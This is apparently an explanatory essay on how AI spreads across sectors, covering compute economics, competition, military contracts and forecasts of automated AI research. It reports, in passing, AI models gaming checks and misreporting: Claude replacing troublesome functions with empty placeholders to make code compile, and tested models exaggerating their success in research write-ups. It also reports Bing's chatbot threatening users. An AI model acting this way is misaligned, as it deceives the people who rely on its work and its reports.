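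The tests missed some bugs. Sumner counts 19 things that worked before the rewrite and broke because of it, all since fixed. One broke because a line of code ran in the version programmers use for testing but was missing from the version users received. Claude also found ways to satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked it to get all the code to compile (turn into a program a computer can run), it replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. Sumner had to tell the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject such workarounds.

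Anthropic and GitHub also benefit directly from the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the new version of Bun since June 2026, and GitHub used Copilot to rebuild Copilot.

Much of the world's software is harder to check than Bun. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, explains that the code of an old system no longer fully describes its behavior, because other teams rely on quirks that nobody wrote down. An AI-written change can pass every test and still break something. Downie gives a small example in which a blogging program moved to a newer framework still had to support old web addresses and users' existing passwords. Both *v* and *q* are higher in such systems, so a bank with decades-old software may adopt coding agents more slowly than a start-up, even though both employ programmers.

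The need to reorganise slows adoption in software too. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* reports that agents can finish such projects in months, but that the speed still depends on managing the change within the organisation. This is more credible because Anthropic sells the agents and would have reason to play it down.

### Were the leaders just more digital already?

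One explanation is that the sectors whose tasks best suit AI will adopt it first. A rival explanation is that some sectors adopt every new digital technology early because their records are already on computers and their staff are used to changes in software. On this view, the information sector leads in AI for the same reason it led in cloud computing (renting computing power and storage over the internet).

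Gan's data gives this rival view considerable support. Gan compared 19 American sectors by the share of firms that used AI in 2017, which ranged from 1.5% in agriculture to 7.1% in information. That share has a correlation of 0.89 with the share using AI in 2025–26, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. In 2017, AI mostly meant systems that sorted images, recognised speech or made predictions from data, so language models' strength in coding can't be the whole reason the same sectors lead now. The 2017 share also has a correlation of 0.92 with the use of cloud computing and 0.90 with the use of specialised software.

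In these correlations, each firm counts once. When Gan instead used the share of employees who worked at AI-using firms in 2017, the correlation with later adoption fell to 0.32, because a few large firms in retail, transport and manufacturing strongly influenced the figures. Those firms had often bought robots, and this measure's correlation with robot use is 0.79. Early robot use is evidently a poor predictor of whether the rest of a sector will take up chatbots.

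With nineteen sectors, the correlation of 0.89 is unlikely to be due to chance. A standard calculation gives a range of about 0.73 to 0.96. The same calculation gives a range of about −0.16 to 0.68 for the correlation of 0.32, so there may be no relationship in that case.

But 19 sectors are too few to show which characteristic matters. Cloud use alone accounts for about 85% of the variation in 2017 AI use, so hardly any sectors had one without the other. We would need several sectors with little cloud computing but many suitable tasks, and several with the reverse, but few of either exist. Gan had the same problem when studying employment. When Gan controlled for cloud and software use, the link between AI use and the faster decline of first-draft occupations changed sign and was no longer statistically significant.

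Sector averages also hide differences between the firms and tasks inside each sector. Gan tried a finer measure, the share of AI specialists among the staff of 198 industries in 2016. It predicts later adoption fairly well across 45 broader industries (a correlation of 0.57), but much less well within sectors (0.21). The lower correlation is weak evidence that readiness is unimportant within sectors, because the official data lists zero specialists for 158 of the 198 industries, often because the numbers were too small to publish.

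Evidence also suggests that tasks matter. Appel and colleagues found that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use between American states. More generally, people use Claude more in states where the mix of jobs resembles the mix of tasks people bring to Claude. Part of this is almost true by definition, since programmers are heavy users of Claude. States with many programmers also tend to have more digital businesses, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of tasks from that of readiness either.

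Tasks don't seem to be the only reason people in some states use AI more than people in others. Use per person became noticeably more even across states between August and November 2025. The mix of jobs in a state hardly changes in three months, so familiarity with AI, or access to it, must have spread. Appel and colleagues estimate that if the gap kept closing at that pace, use per person would be equal across the country within two to five years, though they acknowledge that three months is a short period from which to project years ahead.

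A better test would compare different tasks within the same firm, where digital readiness varies little. In Ramp's spending data, engineering teams account for most AI spending, which suggests that tasks matter a great deal within firms. But the data pools many firms, including a lot of software companies, so it isn't quite the right comparison. Most plausibly, readiness strongly influences which sectors start early, while the nature of the tasks determines where in a firm AI gets the most use.

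### What it costs to change, and what there is to gain

Digital readiness matters largely because it lowers the cost of co-invention, which makes up most of *F* in the formula. Bresnahan and Greenstein introduced the term in a 1996 study of how large companies moved to client/server computing, in which desktop computers draw on shared central machines. Besides buying the machines, companies had to invent new ways of working with them.

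In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) review the research that followed and argue that it overemphasizes these costs. Each technology also has a distinct benefit, which is worth more to some users than to others. Steam provided power and the internet made communication cheap, so there was no reason to expect the same firms to want both first.

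A study by Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000 found that advanced internet systems, such as software that coordinates a company's orders, stock and accounts, were more common in big cities. These systems take expertise to install, and cities have more experts. Email and web browsing were somewhat more common in smaller places. They took little expertise, and a business far from its customers and suppliers had more to gain from cheap communication. If adoption had depended only on co-invention costs, meaning the costs of adapting a technology to a particular business, cities would have led in both.

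Some early adopters in this research did badly. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of electronic medical records by Dranove and others. It found that large hospitals, and hospitals in cities with many health-technology workers, cut their costs after several years. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption and had gained little. A survey that counts adopters would not distinguish between the two groups.

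Even firms that do well often wait for the gains. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, cited by Agrawal and colleagues, found that measured productivity tends to fall in the first years after firms invest in information technology and to rise later. Firms pay for reorganisation before they collect the gains, so those that can afford to wait have an advantage.

The AI of a few years ago, which mainly made predictions from data, followed the same pattern. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Bresnahan argued in 2020 that only information technology companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon had gained much productivity from AI. These companies already had the data and could redesign their services around the predictions. Banks got better at catching fraud by using AI, but otherwise worked much as before.

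The formula treats a firm as a single decision-maker, which Agrawal and colleagues show can be badly misleading. They start with an AI that Mullainathan and Obermeyer built using data from 246,265 emergency visits to a hospital. It predicted heart attacks better than doctors did and could have found more of them with the same number of tests. Doctors can order catheterisation, an invasive procedure that costs about $28,000 but finds the blockage and allows treatment at once, or a stress test, which costs about $4,000 but is less accurate.

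Agrawal and colleagues use rough, illustrative figures to compare what doctors and administrators would want. If a patient has a 15% chance of a heart attack, both prefer to begin with the stress test. If a better AI identifies a group of patients whose chance is 50%, doctors still prefer the stress test, whose net benefit they reckon at $125,450, against $122,000 for going straight to catheterisation. Administrators prefer catheterisation, which brings the hospital $9,250, against about $8,560 for the stress test. At 99%, both prefer catheterisation.

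A more accurate AI can therefore create a new dispute. Administrators could stop offering stress tests, but doctors might resist or a regulator might intervene, and the hospital may decide that better predictions are not worth the conflict. It would then never collect the data that might have made the AI accurate enough for administrators and doctors to agree.

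## How does competition push AI into early use?

Firms, AI developers and governments all have rivals, though the formula for adoption leaves out a firm's rivals. Competition among developers favours the users who pay most for computing power, above all programmers. Competition among the firms that buy AI matters most where customers can easily switch suppliers. Competition among states has given armed forces early access to new models, although little of the developers' revenue comes from the military.

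### Who gets scarce computing power?

Computing power is the largest expense of a leading AI developer. Anthropic disclosed its accounts in October 2026 in a prospectus, which a company must file before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion. Two quarters earlier, it had earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing power, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). OpenAI was much further from covering its costs in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to press reports summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors had to make up the difference. Revenue also matters to a developer that depends on investors, because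 it helps persuade them that the next data centre will pay for itself.

Developers can't always buy as much computing power as they want. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic has at times asked cloud providers for more than they would supply. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power. Software companies want 80 units and would pay $3 per unit, law firms want 40 and would pay $2, and free users want 100, for which advertisers would pay 50 cents per unit. The developer earns most by giving the software companies 80 units, the law firms 20 and the free users none. If its capacity doubles, the law firms get all 40 units they want and the free users get 80. A shortage therefore delays adoption by everyone except the highest bidders, even if the model is equally good at all three groups' tasks.

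How a developer charges also affects whom it wants to serve. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $13.06 billion from customers who pay for what they use and $3.22 billion from subscriptions, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Each extra task brings in more money from a customer who pays by use but not from a subscriber who has already paid the monthly fee, so a developer short of computing power has reason to tighten subscribers' limits first. It is reasonable to infer from the prices that subscribers come second at Anthropic, though the company has not confirmed this. Anthropic acknowledges that it has changed usage limits, but its prospectus does not disclose how it divides computing power among customers.

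Programmers are also unusually heavy users. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users of Claude who don't use it for coding cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of business users who have Claude Code cost about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month. They also use far more computing power, so their higher spending doesn't mean they pay more per unit. But because they spend more in total, a sales team would rather win over a software department than a legal department of the same size.

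Subscriptions suit individuals and small firms that want a predictable bill, and free access brings in people who may later persuade an employer to buy. Anthropic counts the cost of free access as marketing, and 华尔街见闻 describes how programmers who started using Claude on their own helped it spread inside companies. Advertising makes it worthwhile to serve people who would never pay for AI, particularly when they are about to buy something, and it rewards short, cheap answers over long tasks by agents. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue was $2 billion before the Christmas shopping season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, so advertising at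 those rates would make up about 5 to 8% of the total. That is too little so far to make a developer focus less on business customers.

The shortage of computing power may turn into a surplus. Anthropic has committed at least $542 billion to future computing power and infrastructure, by Forlini's count, and some of the capacity will not arrive until 2028 or later. Tully puts the total at $630 billion and reports that 70% of that value can't be cancelled. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave at short notice. If demand from programmers levels off, Anthropic would have to pay for idle chips or sell computing time more cheaply, and sectors that can't justify today's prices could then afford much more AI.

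### The move to Anthropic

Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's business customers in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). These figures alone don't show that businesses switched developers, because a business can pay both. The table combines figures from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) and Kharazian. Its last column gives the minimum share of businesses that paid both developers, calculated by adding the two developers' shares and subtracting the share that paid for any AI.

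| Share of Ramp's business customers | Pay for any AI | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Pay both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 44.8% | 14.3% | 35.8% | 5.3% |
| January 2026 | 46.8% | 19.5% | 35.9% | 8.6% |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | 44.8% | 40.6% | 28.6% |

Anthropic gained 30.5 points over the year, but OpenAI also gained 4.8. By October 2026 at least half of the businesses that paid for AI paid both companies. Most of Anthropic's growth probably came from businesses that already had an AI supplier and added a second one, so it is stronger evidence of existing users deepening their use than of AI reaching new kinds of firm.

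Competition has so far led AI developers to pursue the same first customers, programmers. Kharazian thinks SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is following Anthropic's path by starting with a coding product and then offering a more general agent. The share of Ramp's customers that paid SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%. A third competitor for programmers should lower prices. Lower prices matter more to departments such as customer support than to programmers, because Kharazian expects those departments to choose cheap, fast models over the most capable ones.

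### New models and borrowed money

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old, according to Azhar (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*. Delaying a release would lose the company less than this figure suggests, because many customers would keep paying for the older model, though some would switch to a rival. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by 45% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to models that users disliked and partly to an impressive one from OpenAI. OpenAI's own growth slowed soon afterwards, which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, connects to a weak launch. Developers therefore have good reason to release models quickly, but customers notice a poor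 one within months.

Investors can pay for computing power before customers do. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was worth about $81 billion, the largest on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. New shareholders will want growth, though they have limited power to demand it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company the founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the law requires Anthropic to balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit. A falling share price could still put pressure on the founders by making it harder to raise more money.

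Much of the rest of the money is borrowed. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". For example, Anthropic's accounts show that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. If AI earns less than these companies expect, they lose as lenders, suppliers and shareholders at once.

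A financial shock could change the order of adoption. While funding is plentiful, a developer can afford to build products for hospitals or schools that may take years to make money. If lenders withdrew, the developer would need revenue immediately and would probably focus even more on selling to software companies.

### When a rival adopts first

A firm that buys AI often chooses between adopting it now and adopting it later. A simple game with two identical firms shows how competition affects that choice. All the numbers are invented and are in millions of dollars.

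Each firm will eventually gain 12 from AI. Adopting now costs 10, mostly for reorganising work, but brings an extra year of savings worth 1. Adopting a year later costs 7, because the tools have improved, or only 4 if the rival went first, because the second firm can learn from the rival's successes and mistakes. If only one firm adopts now, it also takes customers worth *s* from the firm that waits.

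If both adopt now, each makes 12 + 1 − 10 = 3. If both wait, each makes 12 − 7 = 5. If only one adopts, it makes 3 + *s* and the other makes 12 − 4 − *s* = 8 − *s*.

| One firm's profit | *s* = 7 | *s* = 3 | *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt now | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this firm adopts now | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the rival adopts now | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Both wait | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Result | Both adopt now | One adopts, one waits | Both wait |

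When *s* is 7, each firm does better by adopting now, whatever its rival does. It makes 3 instead of 1 if the rival adopts, and 10 instead of 5 if the rival waits. Both firms therefore adopt and make 3 each, although they would have made 5 each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

When *s* is 1, a firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. When *s* is 3, it does better by adopting if its rival waits (6 versus 5) and by waiting if its rival adopts (5 versus 3). The game does not determine which firm goes first. If neither firm knows the other's plan, each adopts with probability one-third in the balanced solution, so both wait four times in nine.

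In general, a rival's adoption forces a firm to follow if *s* is above 5, and no firm wants to go first if *s* is below 2. The pressure should be strongest where products are similar and customers can switch quickly, as in software and much of finance. It should be weaker for a town's only hospital. The surveys show the same order of adoption, but software and finance were also more digital to begin with, so this is weak evidence that competition caused the order.

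AI prices are falling. Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens fell by 21% in a month, and Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by 40% compared with Opus 5. But a firm that pays by use has little reason to wait, because it will get next year's lower price even if it starts today. It loses by starting early only on spending it can't recover, such as staff training, custom software or a long contract with a minimum spend. Anthropic now offers discounts for multi-year contracts of that kind, and customers who accept one give up part of the advantage of paying by use.

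The chance to learn from other firms' mistakes is a better reason to wait. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by about May, according to *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*, a newsletter article. A firm that starts a year later can learn from this and set spending limits from the first day. But companies rarely publicise their mistakes, so it will hear about only some of them.

### Armed forces and governments

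In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Even the full amount would have been less than 2% of what Anthropic earned in the second quarter of 2026. In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced deals in which the same four companies offered their models to civilian agencies for $1 or less per agency. The developers presumably hoped that agencies would get used to their products and pay more later.

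Rivalry between states also changed what developers would allow. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and its executives cited global competition for AI leadership. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that called for his department to get the newest models within 30 days of public release and for contracts to permit "any lawful use". Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, whose behavior does not fully match what people intend.

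Anthropic refused to accept those terms unless they barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The department replied that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said the department would label the company a risk to its supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. It said the agreement accepted lawful use in general but also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month.

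OpenAI stepped in quickly, which shows how little one developer's conditions can restrain a government that has other suppliers. A developer has even less power to restrain a government when anyone can download its models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the Chinese military had requested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in tenders, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that ran on them. DeepSeek publishes its models, so an army can run them on its own computers without the company's consent.

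In the two-firm game, *s* for an armed force could be the loss of a war. Armies also keep their progress secret, so each may assume that the other has already adopted. These stakes and the secrecy make waiting look dangerous, even when the technology is unreliable and next year's version would be much better. However, a contract or a strategy is evidence only of access, and soldiers may use the models much less than the announcements suggest.

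### Does competition bring AI into use too soon?

Microsoft's release of a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023 is one of the best-documented cases of haste. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that the company had made Google "dance". In long conversations, the chatbot threatened some users and told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, which fixed much of the problem. Rivalry with Google was clearly part of the reason for the launch, though we can't be sure that more time would have revealed the problem.

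In March 2025, Apple postponed a more capable version of its assistant Siri, even though its rivals already had popular chatbots. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, later explained that the new Siri did not work reliably enough. Apple valued its reputation for finished products more than an earlier launch. Competition still had an effect, since Apple had announced the new Siri in 2024 and advertised it with new phones, long before it was ready.

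Business customers also restrain developers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes adoption of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as "mediocre", and Mowshowitz mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps users' data. A company that can test a model on its own work and stop using it at short notice does not have to trust the developer's claims. Such testing works best for tasks like coding, where a buyer can find many faults in a few days.

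Liability is a weaker restraint for now. Anthropic warned investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the company that uses it, and that human reviewers may not keep up with agents' work. It also warned that a severe accident could cost more than insurers can cover, according to Franzen. This uncertainty probably makes banks and hospitals more cautious. But a small company with few assets can't pay for a large accident whatever the law requires, so it has less reason to wait.

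## Will AI research be transformed before the wider economy?

An AI developer can use a new model in its own research before any customer can buy it. It has no supplier to negotiate with, and a failed experiment wastes some computing time but harms no patient or client. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this internal use to cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that happens because AI does the research that improves AI. AI developers would then be the first sector that AI transforms, at a time when most other industries had changed much less. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, expected roughly the reverse, with AI taking over a large share of ordinary work before it can fully replace researchers.

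If the AI Futures Project is right, hospitals and builders will adopt far more capable systems than banks and software firms started with, so today's adoption rates are a poor guide to how later sectors will use AI.

### How much has internal use sped up AI research?

AI already writes most of the code at the leading developers, and other measures of internal use have risen steeply. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development (R&D), up from under 1% six months earlier. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who use AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. If those figures are per person, the higher one comes to about $147,000 a month, or 14 times what the top 1% of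 Ramp's business customers spend per employee. The comparison is rough because it sets OpenAI's heaviest users against company averages, but no sector in the surveys comes close.

Heavy use doesn't prove faster progress. The most direct attempt to measure progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the assessment, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

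The main public evidence for a speed-up in AI progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can therefore check part of the case for a speed-up, but must rely on METR's judgment about how much of it AI caused.

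People who see only public models might miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public releases alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The faster trend becomes clear only when internal models are included. The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI looked for it across several measures of capability and found it mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

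Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the work researchers get done. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

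Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research effort is the square root of labour multiplied by computing power for experiments, so tripling research effort with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra estimates a speed-up in labour of about 10 times, with great uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The match is mildly reassuring, though people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

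### METR's time horizons

METR also measures public models, mainly on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for the probability that a model succeeds. A curve of this type is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. If *b* were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 90% of three-hour tasks but only 10% of tasks that take 243 hours.

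*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. It estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would multiply the horizon by ten, to nearly seven working weeks.

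The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value for an estimated 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

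It is also unclear what horizon a model would need to replace a researcher. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite horizon would be enough even to replace programmers. Much of research is deciding what is worth doing, and METR's newer tasks are meant to test some of that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, though from a lower level.

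### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives forecasts for two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The second is a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at virtually every task and could do all white-collar work.

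All the forecasters now think the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that the second will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the AI researcher soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their model's probability of an effect that large by November was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. They then extrapolated from the new data in several ways.

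| What they extrapolate | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try), in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
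| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic, and an error in that data would shift several of the dates together. The February date seems the least reliable. It comes from the few model runs that happened to match an outcome that was very unlikely under the model, and those runs may match it for the wrong reasons. However, the forecast as a whole is based on a real and surprising speedup in research, which anyone who expects research to remain mostly human for another decade also has to explain.

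If the gap between the two milestones is only months, AI could do a lawyer's work soon after it could do an AI researcher's. But a law firm would still need to buy the system, reorganise and satisfy its regulators. AI research could therefore be the first activity that AI transforms, even if AI becomes capable of everything else in the same year.

### The case for broad automation

Erdil and Barnett set out the opposing view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that a technology that automated all R&D and nothing else would be very valuable, adding at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they dispute that R&D would be the most valuable use of AI.

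Erdil and Barnett start with how much research has contributed to growth. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that came from capital deepening (giving each worker more or better equipment), and 0.8 points came from total factor productivity, the growth not explained by labour and capital. By official estimates, privately funded R&D contributed 0.2 points of this, and they infer from another study that public R&D added about as much. Research therefore accounts for about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly 20%. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

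A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, which they estimate is about five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. An AI system that can do many kinds of work therefore has a far larger market outside research. A company that pays for research also captures only part of the benefit, because competitors copy its ideas.

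Third, Erdil and Barnett argue that by the time AI can do a scientist's whole job, it will also be able to do most other jobs, and many of those will already have been automated. They took 14 tasks from an official list for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and running studies.

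AI research may be a special case because it improves AI itself, which could then speed up further research. Erdil and Barnett doubt that this feedback loop could continue for long with a fixed stock of computing power. Computing power for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that software progress depends on experiments. If so, researchers who think faster will soon be limited by how quickly they can get experimental results.

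### What survives the objections

One objection is that the 20% figure understates research's contribution. Better technology is part of the reason firms invest in new equipment, so some of the growth credited to capital deepening belongs to research. In the standard textbook growth model, with labour's share at 0.6, research's long-run contribution would be 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67 points, which is 35% of productivity growth instead of 20%. This weakens the claim but doesn't overturn it. A bigger problem is that the historical figures come from a period when the number of researchers grew slowly, so they don't show what would happen if AI multiplied research labour by 100.

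The argument about timing works much better for biology than for AI, because studying tissue samples requires a laboratory, while AI researchers need only access to many computers. Critics of the essay give several other reasons to expect early automation of AI research. The researchers earn very high salaries, few regulations apply to them, and their employers know exactly what the job involves. Unlike surgeons, AI researchers can also tolerate many failures if one idea in a hundred works. In the earlier adoption formula, the human cost *w* is therefore high, and the reorganisation cost *F* and the loss from an undetected error *L* are both low.

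Erdil and Barnett also noted that researchers had historically automated much of their programming without any dramatic acceleration in science. That was a fair point in 2025, when coding agents were weak, but it is outdated given METR's findings at Anthropic.

The critics' other main point is that economic value is the wrong measure, because a government that fears a rival may care more about faster progress in weapons, chips and AI than about cheaper office work. This doesn't change the comparison of markets. Most paid work is outside research, so most of the revenue from AI probably will be too. But AI research can be transformed first without being the largest market, just as printing electrified early without being the largest industry.

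### GATE, a model of broad automation

Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) simulates how broad automation might affect growth. In the model, investors pay for chips and better algorithms, which increase the computing power available to AI. AI can then do a larger share of tasks, which raises output. Some of the extra output goes into more chips, and the cycle repeats.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth speeds up well before AI can do everything. World output may grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which the paper calls explosive, requires automating 50 to 70% of tasks.

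Sceptics usually answer that the tasks AI can't do will hold everything back. GATE allows for this with a number *ρ*, set at −0.65, where a lower value means that tasks substitute for each other less easily. A simplified version of the calculation shows why growth is still fast. If AI does 30% of tasks in unlimited quantity and everybody moves to the remaining 70%, output is multiplied by

0.7^(1/*ρ* − 1) ≈ 2.5

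That is about 20% growth a year over five years. If nobody can change tasks, output rises to only 1.7 times its starting level, which is growth of about 12% a year.

The speed of these results follows from two assumptions. AI labour can multiply as fast as people can build chips and improve algorithms, and AI starts doing each task as soon as it is able to. GATE doesn't include a delay like the four decades factory owners took to work out how to use electric motors. It also leaves out robots, as well as an intelligence explosion that runs on software alone, which could speed up AI research. We therefore can't use GATE to tell whether AI research or the wider economy will change first, because it omits the main thing that might affect the timing of each.

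Epoch added three optional assumptions to the model to make its predictions less extreme: developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12% a year at 40% automation and still becomes explosive near full automation. Potlogea and Ho consider the default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, but they ended up thinking that large accelerations were easier to get than they had expected.

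The model's investment result is harder to accept. It implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of everything it produced. With the first two additions, the share falls to 15%, still far above actual spending. Either investors were spending much too little, or they could see obstacles that GATE leaves out, and slow adoption is an obvious candidate.

### Can AI do the research itself?

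AI can write most of a developer's code without doing most of the research. If programming takes half of a researcher's time, making it instant can at most double what the researcher gets done. Two tests in 2026 looked at the rest of the job.

In the first test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen the paper that introduced it. They ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both exaggerated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully match it.

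The test covers only one invention. Epoch compared the models with a published success, which most human researchers would also fail to match within a few days. A developer can also run thousands of attempts and keep the best.

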